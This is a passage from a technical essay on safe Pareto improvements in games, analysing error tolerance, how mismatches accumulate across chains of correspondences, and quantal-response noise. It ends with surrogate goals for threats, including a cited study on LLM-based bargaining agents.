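The player is therefore no worse off on average if ε is at most the average margin divided by *R*. No player is worse off on average if the mismatch probability is at most the smallest of these ratios. Unlike payoff slack, the ratio doesn't depend on the units of utility, because rescaling a player's utilities changes the margin and the range by the same factor.

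In the 2021 version of the Demand Game, war gives each country −5 and the harmless clash of leaders gives each 1. The margin is 6 if there would have been a war and 0 otherwise, so it averages 6*p* if war had probability *p*. Without armies, each country gets between 0 and 2, so *R* is 2 and the tolerance is 6*p*/2 = 3*p*. The countries can accept a mismatch probability of 6 percent if war had a 2 percent chance, and 8.3 percent in the mixed equilibrium, where war has a 1-in-36 chance. If war would never have happened, the tolerance is zero, because the ban on armies brings no gain and an error can still leave a country with less than it would have had.

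The countries can't improve on 3*p* without knowing more about the errors. Suppose the chance of war was 2 percent and Aliceland would otherwise have won the desert. If mismatches occur 6 percent of the time and always turn an Aliceland win into a loss, they reduce Aliceland's average payoff by 0.06 × 2 = 0.12, which is exactly what it gains from avoiding war (0.02 × 6). Bobbesia ends up much better off, because the payoffs without armies always add up to 2.

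A less destructive war can raise the tolerance. In the December 2021 draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer, war gives each country −3, so the margin falls to 4 and the tolerance to 2*p*. But the countries also have less to fear from demanding, so in the mixed equilibrium each now demands with probability 1/4. War then has probability 1/16, and the tolerance rises to 12.5 percent.

The range *R* has to cover the principals' true payoffs, including any that an error could bring about. The instructions tell the representatives to treat a clash as −5, but this figure doesn't count toward *R*, because a clash of leaders can't give the countries themselves a payoff that low. If a representative might secretly bring an army, however, one country could end up with 5 and the other with −5. *R* is then 10, and with a 2 percent chance of war the tolerance drops from 6 percent to 1.2 percent.

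### Without beliefs about default play

To use the figure 3*p*, the countries need only a lower limit on *p*, the probability of war. If both are sure that war had at least a 1 percent chance, they can tolerate an error of 3 percent. But Oesterheld and Conitzer designed SPIs for principals who may have no probabilities at all, and who therefore want a change they won't regret in the worst case. For such principals, the bound has to hold for every possible default play, including one in which peace was certain.

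For many SPIs, no positive error ε is safe for every default play. This happens when a player has a margin of zero at some possible default outcome and the transformed game contains an outcome worse for that player than the corresponding one.

The proof uses a case the principals can't rule out, in which the representatives would certainly have produced this particular outcome by default and the transformed game ends in the worse outcome with probability ε. If the worse outcome gives the player *c* less than the corresponding one, the player loses ε*c* on average, with no margin to offset the loss, however small ε is.

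Pareto-optimal outcomes are the main source of the problem. If an outcome is Pareto-optimal among all those the players can bring about, raising one player's payoff there must lower another's. An SPI therefore has to leave every payoff at that outcome unchanged, so its margin there is zero. In the Demand Game, three of the four possible default outcomes are Pareto-optimal in this sense. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the same constraint in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* to show that some games have no SPI based on matched play. The renegotiation programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues replace the default outcome only when it is inefficient, so players whose default outcome is efficient have no margin to cover a faulty renegotiation.

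When every margin is positive, there is a tolerance that requires no beliefs about default play. It uses the stricter version of ε, which limits the mismatch probability given each default outcome separately. Let vᵢ(*a*) be player *i*'s payoff at the default outcome *a*, wᵢ(*a*) the payoff at the corresponding outcome, and Lᵢ the player's lowest payoff in the transformed game. If *a* would have happened, the player gets wᵢ(*a*) with probability at least 1 − ε and never gets less than Lᵢ, for an average of at least

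(1 − ε)wᵢ(*a*) + εLᵢ.

This is no lower than vᵢ(*a*) as long as

ε ≤ (wᵢ(*a*) − vᵢ(*a*)) / (wᵢ(*a*) − Lᵢ).

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the most the player can lose through a mismatch. The belief-free tolerance is the smallest of these ratios over all players and all possible default outcomes. Where wᵢ(*a*) equals Lᵢ, a mismatch can't hurt the player, so that case imposes no limit. For any larger ε, some default outcome and some pattern of errors would leave a player worse off on average.

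A player who meets this condition is protected separately for each outcome of the original game. For example, drivers who would have won the original game of Chicken are no worse off on average, even without counting the gains of drivers who would have crashed. An individual driver may still be unlucky and end up worse off.

The ratio reaches 1 exactly when vᵢ(*a*) is no higher than Lᵢ, that is, when the player's worst result in the transformed game is at least as good as the default. If this holds for every player and every possible default outcome, the SPI is simple. Simple SPIs therefore tolerate any error in matching, unlike SPIs that rely on matched play. The calculation assumes that representatives avoid dominated actions by default. Without this assumption, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who would have defected against a cooperator, for a payoff of 4, loses from a deal that gives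 each player 3.

### Softer conflict, less room for error

In Chicken with Concede, the token game in Sauerberg and Oesterheld turns each default payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash at −9 becomes a token clash at −2, but a win stays at 5. A driver who would have won therefore has no margin and would be 7 worse off after a token clash, so the belief-free tolerance is zero.

The players could have chosen other token payoffs. Suppose that both use *mv* + *b*, with the same *m* and *b*. If they don't crash, their original payoffs add up to 6, so the token payoffs add up to 6*m* + 2*b*. The total can't exceed 8, the most that any outcome of the original game is worth, and the most generous choice is therefore *b* = 4 − 3*m*. The token payoffs are then:

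- 4 − 12*m* for each player after a clash,
- 4 + 2*m* for the winner and 4 − 2*m* for the loser if only one dares,
- 4 for each player if both swerve.

A driver who would have won has a margin of 2*m* − 1, which is negative if *m* is below 0.5, so the published example can't soften the clash any further. The same driver can lose up to 14*m* through a mismatch, so the ratio is (2*m* − 1)/(14*m*). This is the smallest ratio for the values of *m* in the table below, because drivers who would have swerved have at least as large a margin and can lose less. The last column drops the belief-free requirement and applies the average-payoff bound to the mixed equilibrium, where each driver dares with probability 1/6.

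| Token payoffs | Clash | Winner gets (5 by default) | Tolerance without beliefs | Tolerance in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*v* + 2.5 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 0.7*v* + 1.9 | −4.4 | 5.4 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| *v* + 1 | −8 | 6 | 7.1% (1/14) | 7.1% |

Without beliefs, the players can get more room for error only by making the clash more painful. The single factor *m* scales every payoff difference in the game, so a smaller *m* brings the clash closer to the other outcomes but also brings the winner's payoff closer to the loser's. The winner's payoff has the smallest margin for error, and the players can't make the clash milder without reducing that margin.

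They can move a little further in the cautious direction. At *m* = 13/12, the tolerance is 1/13, or about 7.7 percent, but the clash is back at −9, as bad as the original crash, so the token game no longer makes conflict less harmful. A larger *m* would make the clash worse than the original crash. Giving the two players different values of *m* and *b* doesn't help either. The game is symmetric, so averaging any lopsided arrangement with its mirror image gives a symmetric one with at least the same tolerance. Any token game of this kind can therefore tolerate at most about one mismatch in thirteen here without beliefs.

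The last column shows the opposite trend. In the mixed equilibrium a driver wins outright only 5 times in 36, so the average margin in the 0.5*v* + 2.5 game is 7/6, even though the margin for a driver who wins is zero. The payoffs in that game also span only 7, compared with 14 in the *v* + 1 game. Players who trust the mixed equilibrium as a forecast should choose the softest clash for both reasons. Softness trades off against tolerance because the players want protection in case one of them was certain to win.

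The usual way of ranking SPIs doesn't account for how much mismatch they tolerate. In their experiments, Sauerberg and Oesterheld score an SPI by the total gain it brings if all outcomes of the reduced game are equally likely. For Chicken with Concede that score is 2*b*, which is highest at *b* = 2.5, so the top-ranked token game has no tolerance at all. It would be easy to search for a more tolerant one. For a fixed ε, the requirement that each margin be at least ε times the possible loss is linear in the values of *m* and *b*. Linear programming, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld already use to find the best SPIs, could therefore also determine whether any token game tolerates, say, a 5 percent mismatch.

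A positive tolerance doesn't require side payments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. If one country sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Two announcements give 2 each, and two navies give −10 each. The countries can also draw lots among outcomes in which they claim more of the passage, worth up to 7 in total. The proposed token game turns each payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, which again leaves a winner with exactly 5 and a tolerance of zero. (The formula gives −4 for a clash, but the printed table has −5.5, which doesn't fit the isomorphism.) Lotteries over the same outcomes could also produce *v* + 1, which would make the clash worth −9 and the tolerance 1/15, or 6.7 percent.

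### How often is there any room for error?

The room for error in Chicken with Concede comes from the outcomes worth 8 that the players would never reach by default. More generally, suppose that players can make side payments and want an SPI based on matched play. They can have a positive belief-free tolerance only if every possible default outcome has a lower total payoff than the greatest total in the game. If a default outcome already has the greatest total, nobody can gain there unless someone else loses, so all margins at that outcome are zero. Otherwise, the players can take the smallest gap between the greatest total and any default outcome's total, and add an equal share of it to each player's payoff in every default outcome. This gives every player the same positive margin everywhere. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this construction to prove that an SPI exists in such games.

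A game without dominated actions can never meet this condition, because all its outcomes are possible, including the one with the greatest total. Side payments can still produce an SPI in some of these games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is an Asymmetric Chicken without Concede, in which Player 1 gets 6 for winning and Player 2 gets 5:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
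| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Their token game changes Player 1's payoffs from *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leaves Player 2's unchanged. Player 1 gains at every outcome except an outright win. Player 2's average margin is zero whatever the default play, so beliefs about that play cannot create any tolerance for error. On average, Player 2 can at best do as well in the new game as in the old one, and will do worse if play goes wrong in a way that hurts Player 2.

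One-sided improvements of this sort are common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, or 350,000 in all, drawing every payoff independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They removed strictly dominated actions and then checked which kinds of SPI each game had. They tested for simple SPIs, token games, and SPIs that change the representatives' utility functions, as in the Demand Game. They also tested token games in which players can commit to burn some of their own utility, which makes more combinations of token payoffs possible.

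| Kind of commitment | Games with an SPI | Only one player can gain | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed utility functions | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Changed utility functions, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Simple | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Simple, with payments | 10.1% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with money burning | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 13.3% |

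Token games with payments do far better than the other methods on this measure and on the average gain in total payoff, which is 0.151, compared with 0.046 for plain token games. Results were similar with normally distributed payoffs. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that are strictly dominated only by a mixture of other actions, the share of games with an SPI from token games and payments rose from 46.3 to 51.6 percent.

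All these figures assume exact correspondence. The program counted an SPI as genuine if its total gain exceeded one billionth, a threshold meant to screen out rounding errors. The smallest gains in test runs were much larger than that, but the experiment didn't measure how inexact the correspondence could be before an SPI no longer left everyone better off.

The table still gives a rough answer for token games with payments. This method works in 46.3 percent of the random games, but in 71 percent of those (33.0 percent of all games), one player can't gain from any available SPI. That player has no margin, so the tolerance is zero. Both players can gain in the remaining 13.3 percent of games, so only these could tolerate even a tiny error. They include the 10.1 percent of games that have a simple SPI with payments, which tolerates any error. Token games with payments could therefore offer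 some tolerance where no simple SPI is available in only about 3 percent of games.

Games with independent random payoffs are not typical of real disputes, so the 3 percent is weak evidence of how often real conflicts include an action like Concede. Larger random games also seldom have dominated actions to remove, which makes positive tolerances less likely.

Even where both players can gain, they may want different SPIs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that with token games and payments, the two players' favourites coincided in 4.9 percent of all games and differed in 8.4 percent. SPIs also differ in how much error they tolerate, which adds to the disagreement. In Chicken with Concede, a driver who expects to win prefers *v* + 1, which pays a winner 6 and has the most room for error. A driver who expects to lose does better under 0.5*v* + 2.5, which pays a loser 3 instead of 2.

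### Buying a margin from outsiders

Money from outside the game can supply the missing margin. Suppose somebody pays each driver a subsidy *s* for playing the 0.5*v* + 2.5 token game, the softest of the three, whatever its outcome. A driver who would have won now gets 5 + *s*, which is a margin of *s*, and a clash still leaves that driver 7 worse off than a match. The tolerance therefore rises from zero to *s*/7. A subsidy of 0.5 each raises it to 1/14, the same as the tolerance of the *v* + 1 game without a subsidy.

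At a subsidy of 1 each, the tolerance is 1/7, but the players can then use the money much better without a token game. The outcome (Dare, Concede) is worth 8 in total, and the subsidies raise that to 10, which is enough to pay each driver 5, the most either could have won by default. This arrangement is a simple SPI, and because there is no token game, there is no play of it that could fail to match the default outcome. So with a large enough subsidy, the players don't need to trade softness against tolerance.

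Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a way for players to raise such money without a benefactor. The token game's threats require some outcomes to be bad for the players, but the players can make them bad without destroying value. They can commit to always playing the outcome with the greatest total payoff and giving away whatever exceeds their token payoffs. They sell the right to this surplus in advance to an outsider, the "outside bettor", as a security, a contract that pays an amount depending on the token outcome. The players divide the price equally and keep it whatever happens.

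The example is Symmetric Chicken, which is Chicken with Concede with the Concede option removed. Every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total, so payments between the players can't produce an SPI. A crash is worth −18 in total. The token game keeps the original payoffs, and the security pays 6 − (−18) = 24 if both players write "Dare" and nothing otherwise. A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium puts the chance of both writing "Dare" at 1/36 and will pay up to 24/36 = 2/3 for the security. At that price, each player receives 1/3 more than the original payoff at every outcome. The payoffs still have a range of 14, so the tolerance is (1/3)/14 = 1/42, or about 2.4 percent.

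The players get this tolerance without forming any beliefs about default play, because they rely on the bettor's beliefs. If the bettor gives a clash probability *q*, the price is 24*q* and the belief-free tolerance is 6*q*/7. The tolerance in the Demand Game, 3*p*, also grows with the probability of conflict, but there the countries had to be right about *p*. The players here don't need the bettor to be right about *q*, because the bettor has already paid them.

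Two theorems show how widely the scheme applies. The first assumes a bettor who thinks every outcome of the reduced game is possible and will pay something for any security with a positive expected value. An SPI then exists unless all outcomes of the reduced game have the same total payoff and no eliminated outcome has a higher one. By the argument above, every such SPI also has a positive tolerance, since each player gets an equal share of the price at every outcome, but the tolerance can be tiny. In Symmetric Chicken, a price of 0.01 is enough for an SPI but covers a mismatch probability of less than 0.04 percent.

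The second theorem concerns a bettor who pays the security's full expected value, as competing bidders with the same beliefs might. If those beliefs are correct, the players' expected total rises to the greatest total in the game, which in Symmetric Chicken means from 16/3 to 6. In Chicken with Concede, the security pays 26 after a clash and 2 otherwise. It is worth 8/3 under the mixed equilibrium, which gives each player 4/3 and a tolerance of about 9.5 percent. The players could instead sell the surplus from the 0.5*v* + 2.5 game, where the security pays 12 after a clash and nothing otherwise. That raises only 1/6 each, for a tolerance of 2.4 percent. The softer conflict raises less money and so tolerates a smaller error, which means the trade-off persists at these prices.

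The bettor takes an ordinary gamble and may lose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest a version without a bettor, in which two groups of players with unrelated games swap their securities. Neither group then needs a buyer willing to assign probabilities, but each group's gain depends on how the other plays. If two pairs of drivers in Symmetric Chicken make the swap and neither pair clashes, nobody receives anything. The swap is still an SPI under exact correspondence, but it guarantees no margin, and without beliefs about the other pair its tolerance is zero.

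Selling a security could change how the players play. Before the sale, they would want to look as reckless as possible, because the security sells for more when a clash is more likely. Afterwards, the bettor gains from a clash and might try to provoke one, and each player might infer from a high price that the other intends to dare. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, that the bettor can't influence play, and that the players don't revise their beliefs about each other based on the price. An escrow agent can help with the last assumption by holding the money and keeping the price secret until the game is over. If these assumptions fail, the sale may raise the probability of a mismatch by more than its proceeds can cover.

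## Do small errors stay small?

An error tolerance limits the total mismatch between the original game and the transformed one. Theorists usually argue for that match in several steps. In their 2021 proof for the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer delete the four unarmed actions one at a time and then relabel what is left, which makes a chain of five correspondences. The length of the chain doesn't matter if every correspondence is exact, but the errors in approximate correspondences can accumulate. A small error in the payoffs can also cause a large change in play.

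### Errors along a chain

Suppose Φ links Γ to Γ′ with a mismatch probability of ε₁, and Ψ links Γ′ to Γ″ with a mismatch probability of ε₂. When neither link fails, the outcome of Γ″ lies in Ψ(Φ(Π(Γ))), just as in the exact theory. The probability that at least one link fails is at most ε₁ + ε₂, so this sum bounds the mismatch probability of the whole chain. Five links at 2 percent each guarantee only a 90 percent match. In the mixed equilibrium of the Demand Game, the countries can tolerate a mismatch of 8.3 percent, so to guarantee this with five equal links, each could fail at most about 1.7 percent of the time.

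The 90 percent is a worst case, in which no two links fail together. If the links fail independently, the chain holds 90.4 percent of the time, and if one quirk of the representatives makes them all fail at once, it holds 98 percent of the time. A later failure can also undo an earlier one. The four games in the middle exist only for the proof, and nobody plays them. A direct estimate of the mismatch between the first and last games, when one is possible, is therefore better than adding up the links' failure rates.

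The number of links also depends on how the proof is divided into steps. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) allow one step to delete any number of strictly dominated actions. The same derivation then has two links, and an error rate of 2 percent per link would guarantee a 96 percent match, although the representatives have not changed. A step that deletes four actions presumably fails more often than a step that deletes one, so an error rate per step is hard to interpret without knowing what each step contains.

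Payoff slack adds up along a chain in the same way, and so does the total variation distance between outcome frequencies. The stricter mismatch probability, which limits the error separately for each default outcome, can grow much faster. Suppose Γ has a common outcome and a rare one with probability 1 in 2,500, and the first link matches 98 percent of the time whichever outcome would have occurred. In the middle game, the rare outcome's counterpart then occurs about 2 percent of the time, nearly always because the first link mismatched the common outcome. Less than 2 percent of these occurrences began with the rare outcome. The second link can therefore fail in all of those cases while its error for that counterpart stays below 2 percent.

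Together, the two links then give the rare outcome no protection. If the second link's failures depend only on the outcome of the middle game, this can't happen and the errors add. But principals who have no probabilities for default play can't rule out a rare default outcome.

### What happens to the rules of inference

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) treat correspondences as constraints on which outcomes of one game are compatible with which outcomes of another. One can derive new constraints by chaining correspondences, reversing them, or intersecting two between the same pair of games. Intersection is valid because an outcome that must lie in each of two sets must lie in their overlap. A computer can apply these rules until no constraint narrows further, in time that grows polynomially with the number of games.

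These rules don't always yield everything that follows from the assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an older example by Ugo Montanari, in which four variables can each take one of three colours and no two may share a colour. This is impossible, but applying the rules never shows it, because they involve at most three variables at a time and three variables can all have different colours. For arbitrary assumptions about correspondence, deciding whether one game is an SPI on another is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP.

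The rules find every correspondence that follows from the assumptions if the assumptions are *max-closed*. This means that one can rank the outcomes of each game so that, whenever a correspondence permits two pairs of outcomes, it also permits the pair of the higher-ranked outcomes from each game. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that their assumptions about dominated actions and isomorphic games have this property. Their one-sided assumption about games in which one action has become more attractive also has it, as does the assumption that players choose a pure equilibrium where one exists. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that any correspondence that follows from infinitely many games already follows from finitely many of them.

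Everything so far assumes that the constraints hold with certainty, but every valid derivation is still usable when they can fail. A conclusion that follows from *k* assumptions is false only when at least one of them is false, so its mismatch probability is at most the sum of their errors. Each assumption counts once in this sum, even if the derivation uses it several times.

However, completeness does not extend to the probabilities. Suppose three correspondences each leave two possible outcomes for the transformed game, given the default outcome. The first allows *x* or *p*, the second *x* or *q*, and the third *x* or *r*, each with a 2 percent error. Intersecting any two leaves only *x*, and adding their errors shows that *x* has a probability of at least 96 percent. But any outcome other than *x* violates at least two of the three correspondences. Since the three errors total 6 percent,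 two can fail together at most 3 percent of the time, so *x* has a probability of at least 97 percent. Adding errors under the rules does not give this tighter bound, even though these constraints are max-closed.

For finitely many games, linear programming can find the best possible bound. The program needs a variable for every combination of outcomes across the games, so ten games with four outcomes each require more than a million variables.

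In the exact theory, there is a single best correspondence between any two games, because another intersection can only help and repeated use of the rules leads to the narrowest one. With errors, there is no longer a single best, because each further assumption narrows the range of outcomes but makes the conclusion less certain. The principals therefore have to choose between precision and confidence. The result about finite subsets doesn't help, because it sets no limit on how many assumptions a derivation may need, and fifty assumptions with an error of 2 percent each are enough to leave no guarantee.

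### Nearly the same payoffs, different play

The relabelling step requires two games to be isomorphic, and real payoffs may only come close. Someone has to estimate them, and fees or rounding can shift them slightly. It is tempting to assume that if the payoffs nearly match, play will nearly match too. A stag hunt shows why this can fail. Two hunters each choose between stag, which takes both of them to catch, and hare, which either can catch alone:

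| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, *x* |
| **Hare** | *x*, 0 | *x*, *x* |

For any *x* between 0 and 4, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a criterion called *risk dominance* for choosing between such equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, it selects the action that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to take either. Here stag earns an average of 2 against such an opponent and hare earns *x*, so the criterion switches from stag to hare when *x* rises above 2.

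If *x* is 1.99, hunters who follow risk dominance both hunt stag and get 4 each. If somebody writes down 2.01 instead, they both hunt hare and get 2.01 each. An error of 0.02 in the payoffs therefore lowers each hunter's payoff by 1.99. The equilibria hardly move. The two pure ones stay the same, and in the mixed one the probability of hunting stag rises from 49.75 to 50.25 percent. But the hunters select a different equilibrium, and the isomorphism assumption is about which equilibrium they select.

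The jump also occurs under rules other than risk dominance. Any representative that always makes a definite choice, and that hunts stag when *x* is near 0 and hare when it is near 4, must switch somewhere in between. If the principals don't know where, the danger may be modest. For example, if both representatives switch at the same point, and that point is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3, an error of 0.02 has only a 1 percent chance of crossing it. But this estimate requires the principals to assign probabilities to how the representatives think. Without those probabilities, they can't rule out that the payoffs are right at the switching point.

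The one-sided correspondence in the 2025 paper helps a little if the direction of the error is known. Lowering *x* only makes stag more attractive, so two representatives who would have hunted stag should still do so. But if they would have hunted hare, they might change their choice.

In a symmetric game of Chicken, a tiny payoff error can change the predicted winner. After Concede drops out of Chicken with Concede, risk dominance favours neither driver, so an extra 0.01 for winning makes it favour the driver who would receive it. If the original game gives Player 1 the extra 0.01 but a rounding error gives it to Player 2 in the token game, the predicted winner changes from Player 1 to Player 2. In the 0.5*v* + 2.5 game, Player 1 then gets about 3 instead of 5.

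Large differences in payoffs can also be harmless. Under risk dominance, both hunters still choose stag when *x* rises from 0.1 to 1.9. The distance between two payoff tables is therefore a poor guide to the mismatch probability unless one knows how far the games are from the point where the representatives would switch actions.

### Noise that depends on the stakes

Representatives may also make mistakes, and they may make fewer of them when mistakes cost more. The usual model of this is *logit quantal response*. If action *a* has an expected payoff of U(*a*), the player chooses it with probability

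P(*a*) = exp(λU(*a*)) / Σ exp(λU(*b*)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player settles on the best action. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player responds in this way to the others' actual probabilities.

This model breaks both assumptions behind SPIs. Every action has a positive probability, so players sometimes choose dominated ones. With two actions and λ = 1, the worse action's expected payoff must be about 3.9 lower before players choose it less than 2 percent of the time. Player 2 chooses Concede more often than that, about 6 percent of the time, in the equilibrium of the full game where both players most often swerve. Any correspondence that starts by deleting Concede must therefore fail at least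 that often.

Rescaling payoffs also changes play. Multiplying every payoff by *m* has the same effect as multiplying λ by *m*, so lower stakes make players more erratic. Adding a constant has no effect. *Homogeneity Bias*, a paper on fitting such models to groups of players, traces this property to work by Duncan Luce in 1959. A token game that turns *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5 is strategically identical to the original for players who never err, but players with logit noise play it as they would play the original if λ were halved.

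The effect is easy to work out for Chicken with Concede once Concede is gone. If the other driver dares with probability *p*, daring is worth 5 − 14*p* and swerving 3 − 2*p*, a difference of 2 − 12*p*. At λ = 1, the symmetric equilibrium solves

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(12*p* − 2)),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.256. In the 0.5*v* + 2.5 game the difference is only 1 − 6*p*, and *p* rises to about 0.304. The same calculation for the other two token games shows how the error depends on the scaling factor:

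| Game | Chance that each player dares | Average payoff | Average payoff if play had matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without Concede | 25.6% | 2.22 | |
| 0.5*v* + 2.5 | 30.4% | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| 0.7*v* + 1.9 | 27.9% | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| *v* + 1 | 25.6% | 3.22 | 3.22 |

In the softest game, the probability of a clash rises from 6.5 percent to 9.3 percent. This lowers each player's expected payoff by about 0.16, or 12 percent of the gain from an exact match. Both players are still much better off than by default. The *v* + 1 game keeps the original stakes and so has no error of this kind, but in this equilibrium the players still get less from it than from the softest game with its extra clashes. The Demand Game also avoids the problem, because its instructions give the representatives the same payoffs in the unarmed standoff as in the armed one.

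The frequencies in the original game and the softest token game differ by 7 percent in total variation distance, so the mismatch probability is at least 7 percent. The logit formula can be derived by treating the noise as random disturbances to each action's payoff. If each player has the same disturbances in both games, a player who would dare in the original game always chooses TD in the token game, and each player switches from swerving to TD 4.9 percent of the time. At least one player switches 9.5 percent of the time.

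At λ = 1 there is also an asymmetric equilibrium, in which Player 1 dares 88 percent of the time by default and Player 2 hardly ever does. The softest token game makes Player 1 hesitate more often and Player 2 resist more often, and Player 1's average payoff falls from 4.76 to 4.45. An exact match would have raised it to 4.88. The same noise only reduces the benefit in the symmetric equilibrium, but here it makes the stronger player worse off, because a player who already wins most of the time gains little from a softer clash and loses more from erratic play.

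### Do people play differently when the stakes change?

The size of this problem depends on whether the noise in players' choices stays fixed when the stakes change. If it does, halving the payoffs doubles the noise relative to the stakes, and the logit calculation is right. If the noise scales with the payoffs, rescaling should not change how people play, as the isomorphism assumption requires.

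*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) tested the logit prediction in asymmetric games with two actions per player and a single, mixed equilibrium, and found little support for it. The model fitted significantly better when it let some players be noisier than others. This is reassuring for rescaled token games, because the shift from 25.6 to 30.4 percent comes entirely from the logit prediction.

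*Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games* (2018) reports a similar result for larger games. In the experiment, 94 people each played twelve games once, without feedback. Each game had three or four actions per player, and no action was best whatever the other player did. Payoffs ran from £0 to £5 for one group and were five times as large for the other, and each person was paid for one game picked at random. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in any game, and the most common choice was the same in ten of the twelve.

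However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size that matters here. With about 47 people in each group, the difference between choice rates of 25.6 and 30.4 percent has a standard error of about 9 points, nearly twice the difference itself. Detecting that difference with 80 percent probability would take roughly 1,300 people per group. The predicted effect of a fivefold change in stakes is only slightly larger. In the symmetric equilibrium of Chicken, raising λ from 1 to 5 reduces daring from 25.6 to 19.1 percent. The results therefore count against a large effect of stakes, but they don't show that play stays the same to within a few percent.

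The article also discusses Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's earlier review of 74 experiments. In most of those experiments, higher incentives had no effect on average performance. When incentives did have an effect, they most often made people's responses less variable, which is roughly what one would expect if higher stakes reduced noise.

*Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, by Esteban Casanelles and Gonçalves, gives more direct evidence that stakes matter when players have to reason about dominance. It used two games in which repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single outcome. Players with higher incentives chose more strategically sophisticated actions, and more often chose the best response to their stated expectations of their opponents. They also expected more sophistication from those opponents. So the error from deleting dominated actions may vary with the stakes, even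 for the same representative. A person who follows the argument in a high-stakes game may lose track of it in a low-stakes one.

Principals can't settle the matter just by finding a quantal response model that fits their representatives' past play. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game. It makes testable predictions only with further assumptions, such as logit noise with the same λ across games. It is doubtful that λ stays the same in a rescaled token game, and the 2000 experiment suggests that it often doesn't.

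## When does a mismatch shrink the benefit, and when does it do harm?

The effect of an approximate match depends on how the other side responds to it. A principal who gives an agent a surrogate goal hopes that threats will target something worthless, but the threatener chooses the target and whether to make a threat at all. A slight difference in how the agent treats threats against the surrogate goal and threats against the principal's real goals can change that choice, so a small mismatch may have a large effect or none.

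### A model of threats

Suppose a threatener wants something worth 10 from a target, who has left the decision to an agent. If the agent refuses, the threatener always carries out the threat, which costs it 10. A real threat, such as paying for negative advertisements, then harms the target by 30. A surrogate threat, such as burning the same money, doesn't harm the target.

| | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
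|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Agent concedes to either threat | 10 | −10 |
| Agent refuses a real threat | −10 | −30 |
| Agent refuses a surrogate threat | −10 | 0 |

If the agent concedes with probability *q*, a threat is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 to the threatener, which is positive only if *q* exceeds one half. The target loses 10*q* + 30(1 − *q*) on average from a real threat and 10*q* from a surrogate threat. Assume that the threatener knows both concession rates and makes the more profitable threat, or none if neither is worth making. An ideal surrogate goal would make the two rates equal. Here are three ways to miss by a few points:

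| Case | Concedes to real threats | Concedes to surrogate threats | Threat by default | Threat with the surrogate goal | Target's loss by default | Target's loss with the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 60% | 65% | Real | Surrogate | 18 | 6.5 |
| (b) | 60% | 55% | Real | Real | 18 | 18 |
| (c) | 49% | 52% | None | Surrogate | 0 | 5.2 |

In case (a) the threatener switches to surrogate threats, because they earn 3 on average and real ones earn 2. The target concedes slightly more often but no longer suffers when the agent refuses. In case (b) surrogate threats earn only 1, so the threatener keeps making real ones and the benefit disappears. In case (c) the threatener would have made no threat by default, because a real one would have lost it 0.2. A surrogate threat now earns 0.4, so the threatener makes one, and an error of three points leaves the target worse off than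 it would have been with no surrogate goal.

### Direction matters more than size

Suppose the agent concedes to real threats 60 percent of the time. If it concedes to surrogate threats 61 percent of the time, the target's loss falls from 18 to 6.1. At 90 percent, an error thirty times as large, the loss is 9, but at 59 percent it is back to 18. More generally, when real threats were already worth making, conceding too readily to surrogate threats never leaves the target worse off than by default, because the default loss is then at least 10 and the target loses at most 10 to a surrogate threat.

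When real threats were not worth making, the same kind of error can only do harm. An agent that would concede 20 percent of the time can be off by nearly 30 percentage points without consequence, but for one that would concede 49 percent of the time, an error of two points invites threats that leave its principal worse off by more than 5.

In case (c), the agent's behaviour has changed by three percentage points, but the mismatch probability for the whole interaction is 100 percent, because a threat was certain not to occur by default and is now certain to occur. A test of the agent alone would therefore greatly understate the mismatch.

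Such a test may also miss the direction of the error. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) score their methods mainly by the squared difference between the rates at which a language model concedes to surrogate and to ordinary threats. They equate a squared error of 0.001 with a difference of about 3 percentage points. Conceding to surrogate threats 3 points too often gets the same score as conceding 3 points too rarely, though only the first error redirects threats. They also give a reason to expect too few concessions, which is that a model may be less inclined to give in when it knows that the threat is a surrogate and no real harm will follow.

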